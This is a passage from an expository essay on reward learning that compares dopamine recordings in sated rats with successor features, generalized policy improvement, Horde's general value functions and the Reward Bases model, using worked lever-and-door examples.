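Feeding a rat until it is full is a poor substitute for giving it a salt need for the first time, because a rat that fills up on the food it has been working for tastes that food as its appeal declines, and so gets much of the experience that incentive learning requires. Such an experiment can still show whether the dopamine response to a cue falls before the cue has led to the food again, and whether it falls only for the food the rat has eaten.

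Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues tested this in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* (2016). Eight hungry rats learned that one lever gave a food pellet and another a squirt of sucrose solution. Each test session began with an hour's free access to one of the two, and the rats ate 11.5 grams of pellets or drank about 25 millilitres of sucrose on average. They then chose the other reward more often. Meanwhile, the experimenters measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens.

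On the first trial after the meal, the cues triggered less dopamine release than in the preceding hungry session. But release was no lower for the cue that predicted the food the rats had just filled up on than for the other cue. A difference between the cues appeared within the first fifth of the session, after the rats had received the rewards again. By itself, this pattern suggests that fullness reduced the response to all cues at once, and that the cue for one particular food lost value through new pairings with that food.

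The same first trials contain a sign of faster change. After the levers came out, but before any reward arrived, dopamine was lower for the lever whose reward the rats had just filled up on. The rats pressed both levers about equally quickly, so slower movement does not obviously explain the difference. The analysis included seven rats, which may have been too few to detect a small selective effect at the cue. *Reward Bases* simulates these recordings as instant revaluation, but the response to the first cue gives that interpretation little support.

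Robke and colleagues used a task without a lever. They trained rats for ten to fifteen days with a five-second tone that came before a pellet and another tone that never did. In the test, the rats heard the pellet tone three times without food, both before and after a half-hour break in which they received nothing, 20 grams of the same pellets or 20 grams of their usual chow. Each condition included 11 to 13 rats. Dopamine release to the first tone was lower after the pellet meal than after a break without food. After chow, release to the first tone was not clearly lower, but it fell between the first and second tones. Averaged over the three tones, the two meals reduced release about equally.

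Both laboratories found that a meal lowers dopamine release to a food cue on the first trial, but neither found a clear first-trial effect specific to the food eaten. A specific effect would be expected if the cue called up a particular food and the rat judged that food by its own present state. A general loss of appetite would explain the drop in dopamine release equally well. In Robke's rats, pellets had a slightly faster effect than chow, which is weak evidence for specificity, but the rats also took in more calories from the pellets.

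The two studies differ in how dopamine release recovered. In Papageorgiou's rats, release to the cue for the unwanted reward stayed low throughout the session and recovered only on another day, when the rats were hungry again. In Robke's rats, it returned to its earlier level after two pairings of tone and pellet, even though the rats had just eaten. Robke and colleagues describe the two recoveries as consistent, but the rats were hungry in only one of them.

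They think the recovery was quick because the pellet itself still triggered as much dopamine release as before the meal, so each pairing pushed the tone's value back up. A temporal-difference learner whose reward signal ignored fullness would behave the same way. That model would not explain why dopamine release to the tone fell in the first place, or why an earlier study from the same group found that a meal reduced the dopamine response to food.

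### Making a remembered food unpleasant

Other experiments change the value of a food while the animal is not eating it. In *Devaluing memories of reward* (2025), Fry, Russell and colleagues taught mice that a tone came before sucrose, then played the tone without sucrose and made the mice ill with lithium chloride. The mice had never been ill after drinking sucrose, but when they next drank it, their licking pattern suggested that they enjoyed it less. Psychologists call this mediated devaluation. The tone seems to bring the taste to mind vividly enough for the mouse to connect the taste with the illness.

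This happened after 16 pairings of tone and sucrose but not after 64. Long training seems to weaken the link between a cue and the details of its outcome, much as it does for a practised action. The rats in the salt experiment still reversed after at least 50 pairings, so a cue can apparently keep enough detail for a new need to change the response to it, even after training that might be too long for this kind of learning. The comparison is loose because the species, outcomes and tests all differ.

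Stimulating dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area during the tone made mice like sucrose less than unstimulated mice did, and it restored this effect even after 64 pairings. Silencing the neurons during the same phase largely prevented the effect. The stimulation result makes more sense if dopamine helps the animal learn what a cue predicts as well as how good it is, because simply adding reward value to the tone should not have made the sucrose less pleasant.

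The recordings of dopamine release are harder to interpret, and they come from only six mice. The mice learned to associate each of two tones with a different flavour of pellet, and one of the tones then preceded illness. Release at that tone did not change, whereas both rat studies had found a fall after a meal. Release was higher when the mice reached the pellet that this tone had predicted than when they reached the other pellet. The experiments do not measure quite the same thing, because the rats were full at the test and the mice had recovered from their nausea.

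Fry and colleagues explain the increase with a version of the successor representation. In their model, each sensory feature of an outcome has its own prediction error, and the dopamine signal is the sum of these errors. The pellet now predicts illness, and when the illness doesn't come, the resulting error raises the total. The model also reproduces the effects of stimulating and silencing the cells, and the weaker devaluation after long training. The explanation for the pellet response is less convincing, because nausea from lithium takes minutes to develop and dopamine rose as the mice touched the food, before they could have noticed that they weren't getting sick.

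## Successor features: outcome predictions with changeable weights

Fry and colleagues applied to their mice a version of the successor representation, which Peter Dayan designed for a different problem. His *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993) addresses how an agent should apply what it learns in one situation to others. Appearance is a poor guide, because two identical doors in a corridor can lead to quite different rooms. Dayan treated two situations as alike to the extent that the same situations tend to follow them, and showed on a navigation task that temporal-difference learning can build descriptions of situations that reflect this similarity.

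The description is a list of predicted visits, with one entry for every situation the agent might reach. A visit on the next step counts as 1, a visit one step later counts as 0.9 with the usual discount, and repeated visits add up. In the lever example, the entries for pressing the salt lever are 1 for the salt tray, 0.9 for drinking salt, and 0 for the juice tray and drinking juice. To value the lever, the agent multiplies each entry by the reward in that situation and adds the results. This gives 1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, the same number that the single-value agent stored.

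A list with an entry for every situation gets long. A maze with 1,000 squares needs 1,000 entries for each starting square, a million in all, and a robot with a camera will hardly ever see the same image twice. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) predicted features of what happens instead of visits to each situation. They point out that if only a few events ever bring reward, the agent needs no more entries than there are such events. The levers need only two, one for salt and one for juice. If the features only mark which situation the agent is in, the method reduces to Dayan's. Each entry is also a general value function that predicts, say, the amount of salt instead of reward.

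### Why the value splits in two

Write φ for the outcome features on a single step: (1, 0) for a unit of salt, (0, 1) for a unit of juice and (0, 0) for nothing. Write w for the reward weights, which start at (−1, 0.5). The method assumes that the reward on every step is the weighted sum of the features:

r = φ · w = salt × w(salt) + juice × w(juice)

Half a unit of each liquid would therefore earn −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. The value of taking action a in situation s, and following a given policy afterwards, is the expected discounted total of these rewards. With subscripts for successive steps and E for the average over whatever chance is involved:

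Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

= E[φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + …]

= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w

= ψ(s, a) · w

The second line replaces each reward with its weighted sum of features. The third takes w outside the brackets, because it is the same on every step. The brackets now contain the expected discounted total of each feature, which Barreto and colleagues call the successor features, ψ (psi). So if reward is a weighted sum of features, value is a sum of the successor features with the same weights. The weights represent the agent's preferences, and ψ is a prediction of what its behaviour leads to.

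The agent learns ψ with the temporal-difference rule, using the features in place of the reward:

ψ(S, A) ← ψ(S, A) + α [φ + γψ(S′, A′) − ψ(S, A)]

A is the action the agent has just taken, and A′ is the one its policy takes next. The bracket now holds one prediction error for each feature. Multiplying these errors by their weights and adding the results gives the ordinary reward prediction error, which can be zero even when the feature errors are not. If a press unexpectedly brings one extra unit of salt and two extra units of juice, the reward error under the weights (−1, 0.5) is −1 + 1 = 0. An agent with a single stored value learns nothing from that press, while an agent with successor features corrects both predictions.

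Pressing a lever leads to a tray, and the liquid comes one step later, so the predictions settle at (0.9, 0) for the salt lever and (0, 0.9) for the juice lever. The starting weights give values of −0.9 and 0.45, so the agent presses for juice. When the weights change to (2, 0.5), the values become 1.8 and 0.45, and the agent presses for salt on its next choice. The single-value agent needed four more presses of the salt lever, spread over about eighty trials.

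The training is no shorter. The agent has to press the salt lever often enough to learn that it brings salt, while still losing a point each time.

### Two doors

The weights affect the update rule only through A′, the agent's next action, which depends on its preferences. The predictions are therefore specific to one policy. In a small-grid example from Carvalho and colleagues, the predicted count of visits to a square on the way to a goal is 0.16 if the agent wanders at random and 0.66 if it takes the shortest path.

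Suppose the agent now chooses between two doors. Door A leads to a room with a salt lever and a juice lever, each of which delivers its outcome as soon as the agent presses it. Door B leads to a dish with 0.3 units of salt, which the agent drinks on the next step. The agent learns under the old weights, so it goes through door A and presses for juice. Its predictions are (0, 0.9) for door A and (0.27, 0) for door B, which give values of 0.45 and −0.27.

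The weights then change to (2, 0.5). The agent still values door A at 0.45, since it expects only juice there, and values door B at 0.54, so it goes to the dish. Going through door A and pressing the salt lever would be worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If someone carried the agent into the room behind door A, it would choose correctly, because its prediction for the salt lever itself is (1, 0), worth 2 against 0.5 for juice. It makes the mistake only at the doors, because the value of 0.45 assumes that it will press for juice once inside, when it would now press for salt.

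A planner with a model would choose door A at once. The agent with successor features has to go through door A again, and the update then uses the salt lever as the next action because it is now the better one. With α at 0.5, a single visit changes the prediction for door A from (0, 0.9) to (0.45, 0.45). This gives door A a value of 1.125, which is now the higher of the two doors. The single-value agent needed many more visits, but the agent with successor features still has to explore to make this one.

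Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar counterexample, in which changing the best action in one situation changes the successor features of the situation before it. They also measured the effect in a 10 × 10 grid with a goal square to find. When the goal rotated through the four corners, moving every 100 attempts, an agent with successor features needed 34.5 steps on average, compared with 99.5 for an ordinary value learner. That agent returned to fully random exploration each time the goal moved, then gradually explored less.

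When the researchers held exploration at a constant 30 per cent, the agent learned the first goal and then kept running out of time on the others. It succeeded again only when the first goal came back. These failing runs also ended each attempt after 200 steps instead of 4,000, so the agent had less chance to find the new goal. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that successor features suit transfer badly when tasks need different policies. However, their agent kept only one set of predictions, whereas Barreto and colleagues had proposed keeping several.

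### Choosing among stored policies

Suppose the agent also has predictions for a policy that always seeks salt. It can evaluate every door under each stored policy with the current weights and take the highest value it finds:

| Stored policy | Door | Predicted (salt, juice) | Value, weights (−1, 0.5) | Value, weights (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks juice | A | (0, 0.9) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Seeks juice | B | (0.27, 0) | −0.27 | 0.54 |
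| Seeks salt | A | (0.9, 0) | −0.9 | 1.8 |
| Seeks salt | B | (0.27, 0) | −0.27 | 0.54 |

Under the new weights the highest entry is 1.8, so the agent takes door A. In the room it repeats the comparison and presses for salt. Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement. In each state s, the agent compares ψᵢ(s, a) · w across all actions a and stored policies i, and takes the action with the highest value.

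Because the agent compares its stored policies again at every step, it can produce behaviour that none of them contains. Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a commute in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, an overview of their journal article *Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates*. An agent knows three routes to the office: one past café A, one past café B, and one through a park to café A and then café B. When the agent is hungry, the best plan is to go straight to café A, then to café B, then to work. At home, it rates the direct route past café A highest, so it takes that route. At café A it compares again and rates the rest of the park route highest, so it goes on to café B. If it had not stored the park route, it would never have gone from one café to the other.

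The agent's choices therefore depend on which policies it has stored. In the task used in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, a simulated agent that draws on every policy from its training makes the same choices as a planner, while one that draws only on the policies that were best in training makes different choices.

The two-door agent needs a salt-seeking policy before it has any use for salt. It can learn one without ever having sought salt, because it can learn the predictions for one policy while following another. For example, an agent that seeks juice but occasionally presses the salt lever by chance can use those presses to work out what a salt-seeker would do. But its designer has to choose salt-seeking in advance as one of the policies to prepare.

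The salt-lever experiment with rats does not show whether animals have this problem. The salt arrived whatever the rats did, so a prediction of salt after the lever was correct under any policy. A rat version of the two doors would be a better test. While their sodium levels were normal, the rats would learn that one door leads to a spout of strong salt solution next to a spout of juice, and the other to a small amount of salt. When it first needed salt, a rat with predictions only for its old juice-seeking habits would go to the small amount.

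In *Successor Feature Sets*, Brantley et al. tried to avoid relying on a stored list of policies by computing one representation that covers all policies, which an agent can use to find the best behaviour for any new reward. They computed it only for small, known environments and do not expect their implementation to work in large, unknown ones.

### What the method guarantees

Barreto and colleagues proved in 2016 that generalized policy improvement never does worse than the best stored policy, apart from an allowance for errors:

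Q(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

Q is the true value of acting by the rule, Qᵢ is the true value of stored policy i, and ε (epsilon) is the largest error in any of the agent's estimates. In the simplest case, the estimates are exact. If the agent uses the rule for one step and then commits to whichever stored policy looked best, it does at least as well as every stored policy, because the action each policy would have taken was among the options. For the same reason, using the rule for a second step before committing can't make things worse, and this holds for any number of steps.

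The allowance for error matters in practice because a rule that picks the highest estimate tends to pick estimates that are too high. With γ at 0.9, an error of 0.1 in the stored values could lower the return by as much as 2. Barreto and colleagues' program kept correcting whichever predictions had determined the choice, so an overestimate could not persist indefinitely.

A second theorem compares the agent with the best possible policy for the new weights. If each stored policy was the best one for some earlier weights wⱼ, the loss under new weights w is at most

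2 / (1 − γ) × (φmax × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where φmax is the size of the largest feature vector and ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. The first part of the bracket comes from asking how much the reward on a single step can differ between two sets of weights, which is at most φmax times the distance between them. Adding this up over all future steps, with discounting, divides it by 1 − γ. The factor of 2 arises because the difference enters twice: the old policy may be worth less under the new weights than under the old ones, and the best policy for the new weights may be worth more.

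The formula implies that an agent should do well on a task close to one it has solved, but its bound on the loss is too loose to be useful in the two-door example. When the agent has only its juice-seeking policy, the distance from (−1, 0.5) to (2, 0.5) is 3, so the bound is 20 × 3 = 60. The actual loss is 1.8 − 0.54 = 1.26. Even if the task never ended, the loss could not exceed about 20, because no step would bring a reward above 2.

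The agent would need a stored policy for weights within 0.05 of the new ones to guarantee a loss below 1. Covering every pair of weights between −2 and 2 that closely would take more than 2,000 policies. Yet the two policies in the table are enough for any weights in this example, because together they include every outcome the agent can reach. The theorem's guarantee depends on the distance between weights, but the actual loss depends on whether the best behaviour changes. Doubling both weights, for example, can move them a long way without changing the best behaviour.

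### Agents with changing rewards

In the main experiment of the 2016 paper, an agent moved through four rooms containing 12 objects of three kinds, picked up whatever it passed over, and had to reach a goal in the farthest room. Reaching the goal was always worth 1. Each kind of object was worth a random amount between −1 and 1, and these amounts changed every 20,000 steps to make a new task, for 250 tasks in total. The agent had four features, one for each kind of object and one for the goal, and it stored a new set of predictions for every task.

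Barreto and colleagues compared an agent that used successor features with a standard learner that started again with each task and with an agent that occasionally followed its old policies while learning a new one. Averaged over 30 runs, the policy-reusing agent earned about twice as much reward per task as the standard learner, and the agent with successor features earned more than twice as much as the policy-reusing agent.

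This is a large advantage, but the experiment did not test whether the agent could adapt instantly. The agent had to estimate the new weights from the rewards it collected, and its total reward reflected any losses while it did so. It also received a signal at every change of task and could store any number of policies. Barreto and colleagues suggest that an agent with limited memory store a new policy only when the current weights are far enough from all earlier ones.

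In a second experiment, the researchers did supply the weights. A simulated arm with two joints had to reach one of 12 target positions, but was trained on only four. The features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so that closer was better, and the weights were 1 for the current target and 0 for the rest. As the arm practised one target, it improved on all the others, including the eight it never trained on. However, its features had included the distances to those eight targets from the start, so the designers had already chosen which new tasks it would be ready for.

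The 2020 work by Barreto, Hou and colleagues is the closest to the lever example. On a 10 × 10 grid with ten objects, each either coffee or food, an agent learned one policy for seeking coffee and one for seeking food. The researchers then set the weights so that coffee was good and food was bad. The agent did reasonably well from the first step, although it had never learned to avoid anything. A standard learner started far behind, but slowly caught up and finally overtook it.

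Both results come from the stored predictions. The coffee-seeking policy picks up food by accident when food is in the way, so its predictions include some food. When food has a negative weight, the agent avoids steps after which the old policy would collect a lot of it. But each estimate is calculated as if the agent will go back to ignoring food from the next step on, which is not quite what it will do. The standard learner eventually found a policy specifically for avoiding food, which no combination of the two stored policies could fully match.

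### What the features leave out

The method assumes that reward is a weighted sum of the features. Barreto and colleagues note that any reward can be written this way, because the reward itself can be one of the features. But if an agent's only feature is its old reward, new weights can only scale that reward or reverse it. The assumption restricts the possible rewards only when the features are fixed before the rewards are chosen.

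Many ordinary preferences do not fit a fixed weighted sum. A rat short of sodium needs some salt, and its need fades as it drinks. With a fixed weight of 2, the tenth unit of salt counts as much as the first, apart from discounting. The derivation can take w outside the sum only if w stays fixed, so an agent whose weights will change as it drinks cannot get the right value by multiplying its predictions by its current weights. Carvalho and colleagues describe an extension, the option keyboard, in which another learned rule, which needs its own training, chooses new weights in each situation, so that an agent can approach something at one point and avoid it at another.

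The two-lever agent also could not represent a reward for having salt and juice together but not for either alone. A third feature for "both at once" would solve this if it were added before the agent learned its predictions.

Features that are too coarse cause a different problem. Suppose the two features were "pleasant liquid" and "unpleasant liquid", and the agent had been trained with both salty water and bitter quinine. Its predictions would be accurate, and its choices would be perfect under the old rewards. If it then needed salt, no change of weights could make salty water attractive without making quinine equally attractive. This is close to Dayan and Berridge's suggestion that long training can leave an animal expecting "tasty food" rather than a particular food.

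According to Carvalho and colleagues, most work has used hand-designed features. *Does Zero shot Reinforcement Learning Exist* describes successor features as heavily dependent on the choice of basic features, a dependence that matters most for large agents that must respond to a new reward without further training.

An agent can also learn its features. In the four-room experiment, Barreto and colleagues tested a version that learned them from the rewards in the first 20 tasks. It reached good performance sooner than the version with exact features, possibly because the exact features were zero everywhere except on an object or at the goal, while the learned ones were nonzero almost everywhere. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) used the rewards of the training tasks as the features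 and reported very good policies on new tasks almost at once.

Features learned from past rewards can miss distinctions that matter for a new need. If salt and quinine had been equally bad in every training task, nothing in the training would have pushed the agent to represent them separately. Rats avoid this problem with salt because they can taste the difference between salty and bitter whether or not it has ever mattered to them.

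### Where the weights come from

Barreto and colleagues suggest that changing weights could model, for example, thirst and hunger, with w standing for the animal's tastes at a given moment. Their agents, however, get new weights either from a person, as with the robot arm, or by adjusting w until φ · w is as close as possible to the reward they receive on each step.

Fitting the weights is an ordinary regression, which is much easier than learning a new value function. In the lever example, the agent's salt weight is still −1 when salt becomes worth 2. If each taste moves the weight halfway to the reward it brings, the first taste raises it to 0.5, which makes the salt lever as good as the juice lever, and the second raises it to 1.25, which puts the salt lever well ahead. Even a few drops of salt from a spoon, with no lever press, would change the value of every action that leads to salt.

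The agent can also fit the wrong weights without any sign of error. If salt and juice had always arrived together in equal amounts, the weights (−1, 0.5) and (0, −0.5) would predict the same rewards, and the agent could end up with either. Their predictions would differ only when one liquid arrived without the other.

An agent that fits its weights behaves much like Dickinson and Balleine's rats, which had to drink sugar water while thirsty before they worked harder for it. The agent has the outcome predictions but lacks an up-to-date weight.

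The rats in the salt-lever experiment first approached the lever before they had any new reward to fit a weight to, which this agent cannot do. The agent would approach as promptly only if someone gave it the new weight. Successor features explain how a new weight could immediately change the value of every cue that predicts salt, but not how the rats got that weight, which seems to have come from an inborn mechanism.

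Barreto and colleagues note in the 2016 paper that the weights could be a direct function of what the agent observes, so the agent could have them before receiving any reward. This could match the rat more closely. The lever agent, for example, might have a rule that reads a sodium gauge and raises the salt weight as the level falls. A designer could write this rule, much as evolution seems to have given the rat one. If the agent instead had to learn the rule from its own history, the first shortage would produce a gauge reading unlike any it had seen, so the weight it computed would be a guess.

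## Horde: many predictions learned at once by a robot

Successor features predict outcomes that may count towards reward. The same kind of learning rule can predict any signal an agent can measure, whether or not it is tied to reward. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) applies this idea to a robot, using an agent made up of many small learners called demons. Each demon learns one prediction, and all of them learn at the same time from whatever the robot is doing.

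The robot, called the Critterbot, has a comma-shaped body with a tail and three wheels that let it move in any direction. Its sensors measure light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and the distance to nearby obstacles, along with its own battery voltage, motor temperature and wheel speed. It can drive into walls for hours without damage. Some of its readings would be very hard for an engineer to model by hand, because daylight, passing people and the data servers in the next room can affect them.

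### The parts of a general value function

An ordinary value function predicts total future reward under a policy. A general value function has the same form, but the designer chooses each part of it freely:

q(s, a) = E[r(S₁) + r(S₂) + … + r(Sₙ) + z(Sₙ)]

The prediction starts from situation s and action a, and S₁, S₂ and so on are the situations that follow. The policy π fixes how the agent would act after a, which may differ from how it is acting now. The signal r is the number added at each step, such as a sensor reading. The continuation function γ gives the probability, for each situation reached, that the sum continues rather than stops. An optional amount, z, is added when the sum stops. More recent definitions, such as the one in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), often leave z out.

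If γ is 0.9 everywhere, the second signal is weighted by 0.9 and the third by 0.81, which is ordinary discounting. But γ can also depend on the situation, and the sum can end while the agent carries on. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, a racer's spouse may care less about when the race ends than about when the racer gets home for dinner.

In one experiment, a demon learned to predict how long the robot would take to hit an obstacle. Its policy was always to drive forward, its signal was 1 on every step, and its γ was 1 until the front proximity sensor passed a threshold and 0 after that. The sum was therefore the number of steps to the obstacle, each lasting about 30 milliseconds. The demon's only input was which of 26 ranges the sensor reading fell into, yet its predictions closely matched the actual counts.

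A second demon predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning. The experimenters moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held its wheels in the air, and then to a wooden floor. After each change, the predictions were wrong at first and then adjusted. Sutton and colleagues show both results as plots and report no overall error.

### Learning about one policy while following another

The first of these demons predicted what would happen if the robot kept driving forward, but the robot spent part of its time reversing and resting. This mismatch is unavoidable when demons make predictions about different policies, because a robot can follow only one policy at a time. Learning about one policy while following another is called off-policy learning.

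One way to do it is to weight each correction by how well the action fits the policy in question:

V(S) ← V(S) + αρ [r + γV(S′) − V(S)], where ρ = π(A) / b(A)

Here π(A) is the probability that the demon's policy would take action A in situation S, and b(A) is the probability that the robot's behaviour would take it. Suppose a robot next to a wall drives forward 80 per cent of the time, which always causes a bump, and turns away 20 per cent of the time, which never does. A demon predicts bumps on the next step for a policy that does each half the time. The ratio π(A)/b(A) is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for driving forward and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for turning. The weighted average of bumps is 0.8 × 0.625 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is correct for the demon's policy even though the robot itself bumps the wall 80 per cent of the time.

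If a demon's policy never turns, its ratio is 0 whenever the robot turns, so the demon learns nothing from those turns. A demon also cannot learn about an action that the robot never takes.

Because a demon corrects its prediction after every step, it can also learn from short stretches of relevant behaviour. In a follow-up experiment, the robot chose among five actions ten times a second, repeating its last action half the time and otherwise picking at random. Once it started driving forward, it had about a 1 per cent chance of continuing for a full second. A learner that could use only complete runs would have discarded nearly all of the robot's forward driving.

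Ordinary temporal-difference learning can become unstable in this setting when situations share learned weights, as they must on a robot that never sees exactly the same readings twice. The predictions may then grow without limit. Horde used a newer family of methods in which each demon keeps a second set of weights to stabilize the first. The computation per step grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

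Sutton and colleagues tested whether this worked with eight demons, each learning to maximise a different sensor reading while the robot spun left, spun right or stopped at random. The robot did this for 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second. From time to time they paused the learning and let each demon control the robot. All eight ended up performing near the best possible level. For example, one turned the robot until a sensor by its tail gave its highest reading, and another kept it spinning to maximise wheel speed. A single demon that controlled the robot while learning needed about 25,000 steps, so learning all eight in parallel took about half as long as learning them one after another would have.

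In the last experiment, the robot drove around its pen at random for about eight and a half hours, and a demon then learned from the recording how to seek light. When the experimenters put the robot in the middle of the pen facing away from a lamp, it typically turned at once and drove to the lamp.

### How many, how fast and how accurate

Sutton and colleagues write that they had run Horde with thousands of demons, but the experiments they report used one or eight. Two follow-ups provided evidence at larger scale. In *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, Modayil, White and Sutton (2011) had the robot follow the walls of a pen for more than three hours while it learned 2,160 predictions. It predicted the signals from its 53 sensors and 487 of the inputs it computed from them, each at four time spans from a tenth of a second to eight seconds. "Nexting" is a psychologist's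 word for how people constantly predict what they are about to sense, such as the next note of a tune.

A laptop updated all 2,160 predictions in 55 milliseconds, within the robot's 100-millisecond cycle. Most of the improvement came in the first half hour. For one light sensor, Modayil and colleagues compared the learned predictions with those from the best possible weighting of the same inputs, which they calculated afterwards from the full recording. By the end, the gap had almost disappeared. The prediction rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before the robot had passed it. However, all these predictions were for the wall-following policy that the robot was using.

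In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) had a randomly moving robot learn predictions about other policies. It learned 795 predictions, one for each combination of 53 sensors, three time spans and five policies that each repeated a single action. Updating them took 45 milliseconds per cycle. To check accuracy, the experimenters interrupted the robot about every five seconds and had it follow one of the five policies for five seconds. They measured the share of variation that the predictions left unexplained, so always guessing the average would score 1. The mean score finished below 1, so the predictions were informative, but this result is much weaker than the near-optimal one for the light sensor. Some predictions had diverged in earlier runs with more aggressive learning settings.

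The tests took too long to allow many more policies, so White and colleagues replaced them with a running estimate of the error that the learning rule tries to reduce. The robot then learned 1,000 predictions, each for a different randomly generated policy, with each cycle taking 85 milliseconds on a desktop computer. The estimate fell steadily, and it had tracked the test scores well in a trial with 265 predictions. But it can approach zero even when the inputs are too poor for accurate prediction, so the largest experiment shows that the robot was learning and gives little evidence of how accurate its predictions became.

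### Where successor features fit

The salt entry of the lever agent's successor features is a general value function whose signal is the amount of salt received on each step, with the agent's current policy, a constant γ of 0.9 and z set to zero. The other entry is the same except that its signal is the amount of juice. Successor features are thus a set of general value functions that share one policy and one discount and whose signals are the outcome features.

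Predictions have to share a policy and a discount for their weighted sum to equal the ordinary value. Suppose the agent can press a lever for salt or one for juice in the room behind door A. It expects 0.9 units of salt under a salt-seeking policy and 0.9 units of juice under a juice-seeking policy. If it combined these predictions with weights of 2 for salt and 0.5 for juice, it would value the door at 1.8 + 0.45 = 2.25, as though it could press both levers at once. The most it can get from one press is 1.8. Mixing discounts also causes errors. With weights of 0.4 for salt and 0.5 for juice, the juice lever is better, at 0.45 against 0.36. If the agent predicted juice with a discount of 0.5, it would value the juice lever at only 0.25 and press for salt.

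When predictions don't have to be combined in a weighted sum, it can be useful for them to cover different time spans. Byrnes's short-term prediction of salt and his longer-term general estimate would be general value functions with γ of about 0.93 and 0.995, assuming ten steps a second and the invented rates used earlier. A single set of successor features could not hold both, because all its predictions share one γ.

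General value functions have no built-in rule for turning predictions into choices, whereas an agent with successor features multiplies them by the reward weights and takes the action with the highest total. A Horde demon that maximises its own sensor's reading can choose actions, but the system has no rule for which demon should control the robot, and in the experiments people decided. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that they made only tentative suggestions about how an agent could use its predictions.

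*General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) applies the idea to forecasting how long something will last and how it will fail. Its definition of a general value function leaves out actions and policies, keeping only a process that unfolds over time, a signal and a continuation function. Each prediction can have its own time span. Predicting the time until failure has the same form as the robot's prediction of the time until it reaches a wall.

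### Predictions that trigger fixed responses

A designer can also connect a prediction directly to a response, without using values. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (2022), a study of signalling between agents, describes this method and cites a 2014 paper by Modayil and Sutton for it. The designer chooses a fixed response to some stimulus, and the agent learns only to predict the stimulus. It gives the response when the stimulus is present or when its prediction passes a threshold.

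The threshold sets how early the response begins. Suppose the stimulus gives a signal of 1 on a single step and γ is 0.9. The prediction is 1 on the step before, 0.9 two steps before and about 0.66 five steps before, so a threshold of 0.6 triggers the response five steps ahead. A response that needs ten steps to take effect would require a threshold of about 0.38. If the stimulus arrived only half the time, unpredictably, the prediction would never exceed 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6 would never trigger the response.

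The response can also be a message. In *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (2021), a person in a virtual world must track an event that recurs at roughly regular intervals, and a machine partner cues them when its prediction passes the threshold.

Animals have responses of this general kind. Modayil and colleagues mention that an animal expecting a shock to its paw may try to pull the paw away a fraction of a second before the shock, while its heart rate rises as much as 30 seconds before. Dayan and Berridge define a Pavlovian response as one that is elicited directly by the cue that predicts the outcome, regardless of what the response achieves. This definition closely fits the threshold method.

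Suppose the agent has two fixed responses to predicted salt, and a sodium gauge selects between them. A salt prediction above 0.5 makes the agent turn away when its sodium is normal, and approach and nibble when its sodium is low. If the lever's appearance produces a salt prediction of 0.9, the agent avoids the lever throughout training and approaches it the first time its sodium runs low. The prediction is still 0.9, and the agent needs no new weight and no taste of salt in its new state. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) similarly describes Pavlovian responses in animals as combining a hard-wired system, which reacts immediately to states such as hunger and thirst, with learned links between cues and outcomes.

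This explains the salt-lever result more simply than successor features with a changing weight, but it works only for responses that evolution or a designer has supplied in advance. An agent with weights can compare salt with juice and choose any action it has learned leads to salt, including an arbitrary one such as pulling a chain.

The salt-lever experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because it had only one salt cue and measured a response that rats also make to other attractive cues. An experiment with two levers that predicted different amounts of salt might separate them. A rat with a weight for salt should prefer the lever that predicts more, whereas a rat responding to a simple threshold would approach both in the same way. But if the response grew stronger with the prediction, the rat would favour the larger amount under either explanation.

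An arbitrary action is a better test, and Dickinson and Nicholas's experiments come close to such a test. Successor features would have predicted that rats that had worked for salt would press more than rats that had received it without pressing, but the experimenters found no such difference.

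## Reward Bases: a brain model with one value per need

*Reward Bases*, which Beren Millidge and four colleagues published in 2024, turns the idea of weights set by the body's needs into a model of the brain. The animal learns a separate value for each type of reward its body may need, such as food, water or salt, and adds the values up according to its current needs:

V(x) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(x)

Here x is the animal's situation, Vᵢ is the predicted discounted total of reward type i, and mᵢ is the animal's present need for it. Mathematically, these values are successor features with the body's needs as the outcome features, so each has its own prediction error, δᵢ. Dayan and Berridge had concluded that an instant reversal requires a model of what leads to what. Millidge and colleagues' new claim is that the basal ganglia, an evolutionarily old group of structures that help select actions, could produce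 it with several stored values learned in the ordinary way.

Storing a separate value for each reward type does not by itself allow instant revaluation. In an earlier model with several reward types, need scales each reward while the animal is learning. If salt is worth −1 at that time, the model stores a salt value of −1, which stays the same until the animal tastes salt again. Millidge's model stores the amount of salt, 1, and multiplies it by a need weight only when the animal evaluates its situation. If the weight then changes from −1 to 0.5, the value of the cue changes with it.

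### Simulating the salt lever and the full meal

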